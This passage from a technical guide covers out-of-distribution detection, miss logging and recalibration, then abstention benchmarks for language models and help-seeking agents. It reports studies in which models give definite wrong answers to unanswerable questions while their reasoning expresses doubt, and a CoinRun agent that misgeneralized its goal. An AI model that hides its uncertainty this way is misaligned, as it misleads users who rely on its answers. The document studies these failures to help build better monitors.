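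The quality check tested whether a photograph was good enough to grade. It wasn't a pure OOD detector either, since a slightly blurred photograph may be well within the training distribution. But a patient whose photograph falls below the quality threshold still needs an answer, so the routing problem is the same.

The best response depends on why the photograph is poor. If the camera was out of focus, the nurse can take another picture while the patient is still in the chair. If the patient has a cataract or a pupil that doesn't open wide enough, another picture will probably be no better, and the patient needs an eye examination. That usually means another appointment, which delays the diagnosis. A patient who can't travel to it may get no diagnosis at all, so a threshold that looks cautious in the laboratory can leave disease undetected.

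Poor photographs also share causes. A clinic with a badly adjusted camera will produce them all day, so the refusals affect the same nurses and the same community. The Hospitalist reports a similar problem in US primary care, where a study found that photographers needed continued monitoring as well as initial training.

A larger Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, covered 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The screening led to referrals for 31.5% of them because of eye disease, ungradable photographs or poor eyesight. As a safety mechanism, specialists also read every photograph, including those the system had graded as healthy. This didn't reduce the specialists' reading, but it could reveal cases the system had missed. Checking everything is impractical for most systems, so their operators need to check a sample.

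### Keeping records that reveal misses

Flags are easy to review because someone has already looked at them. Misses are hidden among the accepted inputs, where nobody looks unless the maintenance plan requires it. Hodge and colleagues want systems to log any violation of their safety requirements during operation, and want developers to write an update strategy that says how to respond to a monitor's alerts. For an OOD detector, the routine could be:

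1. Log every flagged input and a random sample of accepted ones. Keep the raw input, the score, the threshold, the model's answer, the fallback's response and the version of each component.
2. Have people label both groups without seeing whether the detector flagged the input. They need evidence that the detector lacked, such as a second sensor's recording.
3. Calculate the miss rate and false-alarm rate for each hazard and compare them with the specification.
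4. After any change to the model, detector or sensors, repeat the calibration and the system tests before release.

The system should log the model's answer even when it discards that answer. If the specification counts a flag as justified only when the model was wrong, a reviewer needs the answer to judge the flag.

In a hypothetical month, a system handles 100,000 encounters and flags 2,000. Reviewers find that 500 of the flags were correct and 1,500 were false alarms. They also label 1,000 of the 98,000 accepted encounters and find two that the detector should have flagged, which scales to about 196 misses among all accepted encounters. The miss rate is 196 / (500 + 196), or 28%, and the false-alarm rate is about 1.5%. A team that reviewed only the flags would have found the 500 correct ones but none of the misses.

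With only two misses to go on, the true miss rate in this example could be from about 5% to 59%, with 95% confidence. Reviewers can narrow the range by labelling more inputs whose scores fall just short of the threshold, where misses are often more common. They then have to weight each miss to account for how heavily they sampled its group. If they label half of the inputs near the threshold and 1 in 100 of the rest, a miss from the first group counts as 2 and a miss from the second as 100. They still need to sample the second group, because a detector can give an unfamiliar object a very ordinary score.

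Engineers need to recalibrate the detector even after an update that only improves the model. If retraining doubles the distances between features, a detector that uses those distances will flag far more inputs at the old threshold. Before the new version controls anything, engineers can run it on logged inputs, and they can keep the old version available in case they need to revert.

### The danger of retraining on accepted inputs

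Retraining a detector only on inputs it accepted can make it reject more familiar inputs each time, because the unusual ones are already missing from the training data. Engineers may still choose accepted inputs because they are plentiful and look clean. Suppose a detector flags the most unusual 5% of familiar inputs, and engineers retrain and recalibrate it on the accepted 95%. If the ranking of inputs stays the same, the new detector flags 5% of those as well, so it accepts only 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of familiar inputs. The tenth detector in this sequence would accept about 60% and send the other 40% to the fallback, although the false-alarm rate measured at each calibration would still be 5%.

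Misses cause the opposite error. For example, a detector that updates its own reference data can add inputs it wrongly accepted, which makes further misses more likely. If the model's own answers also serve as training labels, a model that overlooks a porter on a road learns that the road was empty.

The remedy is to train on labelled inputs from both groups. Familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flagged are especially useful because they show where the detector's definition of "familiar" is too narrow, but they are heavily overrepresented in the log. In the invented month, reviewers labelled 2,000 flagged encounters and only 1,000 accepted ones, so each accepted encounter needs a weight of 98 to restore the real proportions. Engineers should also hold back some labelled inputs for testing.

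### A changed population or a faulty detector?

A sudden rise in flags may mean that the inputs have changed or that the detector has stopped working properly. The overall flag rate can't distinguish the two, since

flag rate = π × d + (1 − π) × α

where π is the share of OOD inputs, d is the share of them that the detector catches and α is the false-alarm rate. The classifier in the outcome tree had π = 2%, d = 90% and α = 5%, which gives a flag rate of 6.7%. Suppose the rate rises to 11%. Either the share of OOD inputs has gone up to about 7%, or the false-alarm rate has gone up to about 9.4%.

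Labelling about a hundred flagged inputs is usually enough to tell which case applies. About 58% of them would be OOD in the first case and only 16% in the second, compared with the usual 27%.

If false alarms have increased, the next step is to run a fixed set of stored recordings through the system and compare the scores with earlier ones. If the scores have changed, so has something in the software. Otherwise, the detector is working as before and the new inputs differ from the old ones. The recordings should enter as close to the sensor as possible, because a recording that enters after a faulty module would not reveal the error. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a software module that assumes Celsius when the system assumes Fahrenheit.

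Comparing vehicles or clinics narrows the cause further.

| What the checks show | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Stored recordings get different scores | A change in the detector, the model or other software | Return to the last approved version and find the change |
| Stored scores are the same, and the extra flags come from one vehicle or clinic | A dirty, damaged or badly adjusted sensor | Repair it before using its images for training |
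| Stored scores are the same, and the extra flags come from every vehicle in one place | A local change, such as roadworks | Label a sample and restrict the route if the model makes errors there |
| Stored scores are the same, and familiar inputs score higher everywhere | A new season or a change in appearance | Check that the model is still right, then recalibrate |
| Stored scores are the same, and most extra flags are truly OOD | A changed population | Keep the flags, check the fallback's capacity and collect data for retraining |

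Raising the threshold would reduce the number of alarms in every row, but in the last row it would do so by letting more unfamiliar inputs through.

A steady flag rate can be misleading too. Suppose the share of OOD inputs doubles to 4% while the share the detector catches falls from 90% to 45%. The flag rate barely changes, from 6.7% to 6.6%, but the number of missed OOD inputs rises from 20 to 220 per 10,000 inputs. Only the labelled sample of accepted inputs would show this increase.

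## Applying the procedure to language models and agents

To label an input as OOD, a reviewer needs some idea of what the training data contained. Reviewers can rarely get this information for a large language model, which learns to generate text by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of documents. Developers seldom disclose the collection, and it covers so many topics that nobody can confidently say a question is unlike everything in it.

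A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, but a language model can write anything, so its answer may be partly right, and someone has to decide what counts as an error. An agent takes many steps to complete a task and can go wrong at any of them, so a small error rate per step adds up, as it does in a vehicle.

### Substitutes for unfamiliarity

Designers still have to decide what to flag, how to score it and what happens after something is flagged. They can't test directly whether an input is unlike the training data, so they test for a proxy.

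| Substitute | How to test it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Low competence | Ask questions with known answers and record the errors | Covers only the kinds of question in the test |
| No valid answer | Mix answerable questions with unanswerable ones | A very familiar kind of question can lack an answer |
| Disagreement between samples | Ask the same question several times | The model may repeat the same mistake every time |
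| Distance from a reference collection | Compare the model's features for new text with those for the collection | Depends on who chose the collection |
| Unfamiliar environment | Change the setting in which an agent works | The agent may cope well with the change |

Whether an input is unusual is a separate question from whether it can be answered. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog when the prescription is for 5 mg per kilogram. The question is ordinary, but it can't be answered without the dog's weight. A sum written out in a rare dialect would be unusual but answerable.

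### Selective generation

Measuring unfamiliarity directly worked quite well for earlier, smaller models with known training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarise BBC news articles and gave it other kinds of text. For articles from CNN, a common failure was to return "All images are copyrighted" as the summary. They wanted the system to show only summaries that were likely to be good, which they called selective generation.

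The obvious score is perplexity, which measures how improbable the model found its own output:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(y_t | earlier tokens, x))

Here x is the input and y_t is the t-th of T output tokens. The perplexity is 1.11 if every token has a probability of 0.9, and 2 if every probability is 0.5. A useless stock phrase may have a lower perplexity than a good summary, because the phrase can be very predictable once the model has started it, while the summary could continue in several ways. When used to distinguish CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.424, which is worse than guessing.

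Ren and colleagues used distances between features instead:

1. Average the model's final-layer features over all the input tokens, and do the same for the output tokens.
2. Fit a bell curve to the averages for 10,000 training articles, and another to those for their human-written summaries.
3. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of a new input or output from the matching curve.
4. Subtract its distance from a background curve, fitted to ordinary web text for inputs and to the model's own outputs on such text for outputs.

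Subtracting the distance to the web text helps with text that is far from everything. Suppose an article full of rare names is 120 units from the BBC articles and 150 from the web text. Its score is −30, so it still looks like BBC news. A chat transcript that is 100 units from the BBC articles and 70 from the web text scores +30, although it is closer to the BBC articles than the first text.

With CNN and Daily Mail articles, the output version of this score had an AUROC of 0.958. A simple classifier trained to separate BBC material from web text did better, at 0.989, but it gave similar scores to other publishers' news and to chat transcripts. The distance score separated the two, which matters to a designer who wants to accept one and reject the other. Neither method was reliable in every case. With a translation model, no score had an AUROC above 0.511 on legal documents, perhaps because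 those documents shared so many words with the training data.

Unfamiliarity and quality also needed separate scores. Ren and colleagues compared each score with human ratings of the summaries, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. On BBC articles, the correlation was 0.256 for perplexity and only 0.053 for the output distance. On chat transcripts, the correlation for perplexity fell to 0.068. When they pooled familiar and unfamiliar texts, the correlation was 0.300 for perplexity, 0.385 for the output distance, and 0.415 for the sum of the two rankings.

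All this requires examples of the training data and access to the model's features. A company that buys access to a commercial model usually has neither. It could use a separate model to compare new requests with its own past requests, but the detector would then flag requests that are unusual for the company's customers, even though the commercial model may handle them well.

### Questions that have no answer

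AbstentionBench doesn't need the training data. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, alongside answerable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues sort them into six groups:

- questions to which nobody knows the answer;
- questions that rest on a false premise;
- questions whose answer may have changed since training;
- subjective questions;
- questions whose context lacks a necessary fact;
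- questions that leave the user's intention unclear.

Some of the mathematics questions come from a standard school test, with everything before the final question deleted. A model gets credit for abstaining if it refuses, asks for the missing fact, corrects the premise or expresses real uncertainty. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so differences of a few points mean little.

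The table shows averages across the datasets for nine of the 20 models. The last column is the share of unanswerable questions that got a definite answer.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Unanswerable questions answered anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 31% |
| o1 | 80% | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 29% |
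| s1.1 (Qwen 2.5 32B with reasoning training) | 80% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 34% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (Llama 3.3 70B with reasoning training) | 81% | 54% |

The averages combine very different results. Models did almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers, but they almost never abstained on a set of medical cases with missing details.

Reasoning training teaches a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In the two matched pairs, it raised accuracy but cut abstention by 20 and 28 percentage points. Giving s1.1 more room to reason improved its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The written steps often expressed doubt that the final answer left out. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewards definite answers. But this comparison includes only two open models, and o1, also a reasoning model, abstained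 about as often as GPT-4o.

The doubt in the written steps suggests that a detector could find information that the answer leaves out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) builds a detector on such internal signals and uses it to make the system abstain or ask a clarifying question. The detector flagged underspecified turns in a conversation far more precisely than chance, and the system did nearly as well as one given the correct labels. The detector needs access to the model's internal features, so it suits open models.

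### What newer models do

Models from late 2025 still had trouble with some of these groups. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 on one dataset from each group. The three models abstained on 83% to 100% of questions with unknown answers, but on only 62% to 68% of mathematics problems with missing information and 56% to 67% of questions with a false premise. They abstained on 20% to 73% of questions with outdated answers, though a newer model may have learned the new answer and be right to give it. The samples seem to have been small, since the percentages for subjective questions match a sample of just 14.

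In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), frontier models abstained even less often, on only 18.6% to 41.4% of underspecified questions.

The most recent test includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) made two versions of each of 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research. One version offers the right answer, three wrong ones and the option to abstain. The other replaces the right answer with a fourth wrong one. The table shows five of the eight models, and its last column is calculated from the published figures.

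| Model | Abstained with the right answer present | Abstained with it removed | Share correct when the model answered and the right answer was present |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | about 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | about 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | about 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | about 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | about 58% |

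Across all eight models, removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant only for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first column as a mistake, because a right answer was available. This seems too harsh for a designer who wants to flag low competence, since a model that doesn't know an obscure finding should abstain. GPT-6 Astra was nearly always right when it did answer, but its abstentions greatly reduced availability. It answered about 34% of the questions correctly, compared with 58% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

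Even GPT-6 Astra was bad at detecting questions with no valid answer. It answered 37% of the questions when the right answer was among the options and 26% when that option was removed. If these were mostly the same questions, it usually switched from a correct answer to a wrong one instead of abstaining. The test used a single prompt, and no expert checked the questions, so some of the options counted as wrong may be defensible.

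Kirichenko and colleagues found that an instruction in the prompt can make a model abstain more. Such an instruction doesn't set a reliable threshold, however. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters by telling them how confident they had to be before answering. Adding a line about abstaining made them abstain more often, but not in line with the stated threshold. The measured rate also depends on how one counts abstentions. For one model, a grader classified 20% of replies as abstentions, but the model explicitly declared an abstention in only 1% of replies.

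### Asking the same question several times

If a model gives the same dose in all eight attempts, it is more likely to be right than if it gives five different doses. This check works with any model that returns varied answers, but it multiplies the computation required, and the software has to treat "50 mg" and "two 25 mg tablets" as the same answer.

Developers also use repeated sampling in training. One method that Pan and colleagues compare, R-Tuning, takes 256 samples for each question and trains the model to say "I don't know" if none of them is right. Another gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so abstaining is better when p is below 0.5. This is Chow's rule with a fixed penalty. Developers can move the threshold to t by setting the reward for abstaining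 to 2t − 1, which is 0.8 for a threshold of 90%.

Pan and colleagues' own method adjusts the incentive to abstain on each question according to how often the model's attempts at it succeed. In a single training run with one 8-billion-parameter model, the method beat the fixed reward on only 17 of 31 sets of questions.

A grader marks which samples are correct during training, but the deployed system can measure only whether they agree. If many of the training documents repeat the same mistake, the model may repeat it in eight samples out of eight, and no threshold on agreement will catch it.

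### Agents that ask for help

An agent can ask for help before each step, but this is only useful if it asks before making a mistake. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. In testing, it could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running right.

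At each step, the agent assigned a probability to every possible action. Under one rule, it asked for help when the highest probability fell below a threshold. Setting the threshold at the 20th percentile of the values seen in training, for example, led it to ask on about 20% of steps. When it asked, a second agent, trained in the test version of the game, chose the action. Trinh and colleagues tried five rules of this kind on 1,000 levels. All five beat playing without help, and they did not differ significantly from one another.

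But the agent mostly asked for help after it had passed the coin and reached the right-hand wall. Trinh and colleagues therefore tried Deep SVDD, an OOD detector that maps familiar inputs into a small sphere and flags anything outside it. It worked better than the probability rules, especially when it used the agent's own features, but no better than asking equally often at random moments. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come early enough to help.

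To find out how much better a rule could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two rules in the test version of the game, which a real designer couldn't do. The rule given the game's images requested help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The rule given only the agent's features requested help near ledges, regardless of the coin. Running right had always been enough, so the agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin, and a detector built on its features could not detect that the coin had moved.

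Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended the comparison to 19 environments: three grid mazes, 11 video games and five tasks for a robot arm. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench, lets a rule hand control to an expert and take it back at any step. Each step under the expert's control earns

R − α × R̄

where R is the usual reward, R̄ is the expert's average reward per step and α sets the price of help. If the expert typically earns 10 points in 50 steps, R̄ is 0.2. At α = 0.4, each step of help costs 0.08, so 20 steps cost 1.6 points. At α = 1, an agent that leaves everything to the expert earns about zero. Danesh and colleagues scored each rule over a range of prices, because the cost of an expert's time varies between applications.

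A designer has to choose the threshold before seeing the test environment or the expert. Danesh and colleagues trained a deliberately weak agent on a few training tasks, used the normal agent as the expert, and chose the threshold that worked best for the pair. Choosing the threshold under the real test conditions instead improved the results very little in most environments. But they had left out environments where they couldn't build a suitable weak agent, so the method may not always be available.

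None of the 23 methods was best in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random, at a tuned frequency, was again among the strongest. Simple confidence rules clearly beat Deep SVDD in ten environments, whereas Deep SVDD had beaten them in CoinRun. In ten environments, a rule trained on the test conditions did much better than anything a designer could have built beforehand. The main weakness was therefore that the rules were too simple, since they compare only one score with one threshold.

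None of these agents was a general-purpose language model. The experts were programs that answered immediately, with a fixed penalty per request, whereas people may have a queue of requests. Designers can still use random requests as a baseline for any agent, as they can compare the shuttle's detector with random flags. For an agent that orders medicines for a clinic, a rule requiring it to ask before every order may be more useful than a detector, because the rule works even if the agent doesn't detect anything unusual.

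### Passing the question to a stronger model

Many systems could use a cheap model for most questions and send the flagged ones to a stronger model. This works when the cheap model lacks the skill to answer, for example when a question needs a long calculation. It helps much less when the necessary fact is missing from the question or from both models' training data.

Suppose a small model flags 200 questions and passes them to a stronger model. Half are too difficult for the small model, and half lack a necessary fact, such as the dog's weight. The stronger model answers 90 of the difficult questions correctly. On the incomplete ones, it abstains 40 times and makes up an answer 60 times, so the system gives 70 wrong answers in total. A better model that halved the errors on difficult questions would reduce that total only to 65. Asking the user for the missing facts would have prevented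 most of the 60 made-up answers.

Routing can even replace a harmless abstention with an error, because the more accurate model isn't always the more cautious one. In AbstentionBench, the Llama model with 405 billion parameters answered nearly as many unanswerable questions as the one with 8 billion. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5, since superseded, had the highest accuracy of any model on a test of factual knowledge, at 57%. When it didn't give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one 86% of the time instead of abstaining or answering in part, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 therefore answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly. A designer who chose the fallback model by accuracy alone would have picked GPT-5.5 despite its tendency to give wrong answers instead of abstaining.

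Whether a question can be answered may also depend on the system. *EARS* (2026), a paper on multi-agent systems, points out that benchmarks usually fix the context, while real requests may be unanswerable because of constraints in the particular system. For example, an agent needs access to a clinic's records to say when a dog had its last injection, and a more capable model doesn't make up for a lack of access.

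*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that AbstentionBench has only two classes, answerable and unanswerable. Routing also requires identifying what is missing. The table below is for an invented assistant that answers pet owners' questions about medicines.

| Flag | What is missing | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The question doesn't give the animal's weight | A fact the owner has | Ask the owner |
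| The medicine is not in the assistant's reference list | A current document | Search the official register, then ask a vet if it isn't there |
| Repeated samples give different doses | Skill, or a fact | Use a calculator if all the numbers are known, otherwise ask a vet |
| The owner asks for a plain explanation of a long laboratory report | Skill | Send it to the stronger model |
| The species is one the practice has never treated | Possibly knowledge that neither model has | Ask a vet |
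| Any other flag | Unknown | Ask a vet |

As with any fallback, the designers should test the stronger model on the laboratory reports that the small model flags. They should also test it on reports with a page missing. If it explains results that were on the missing page, the fourth row needs a check that the report is complete before it goes to either model.
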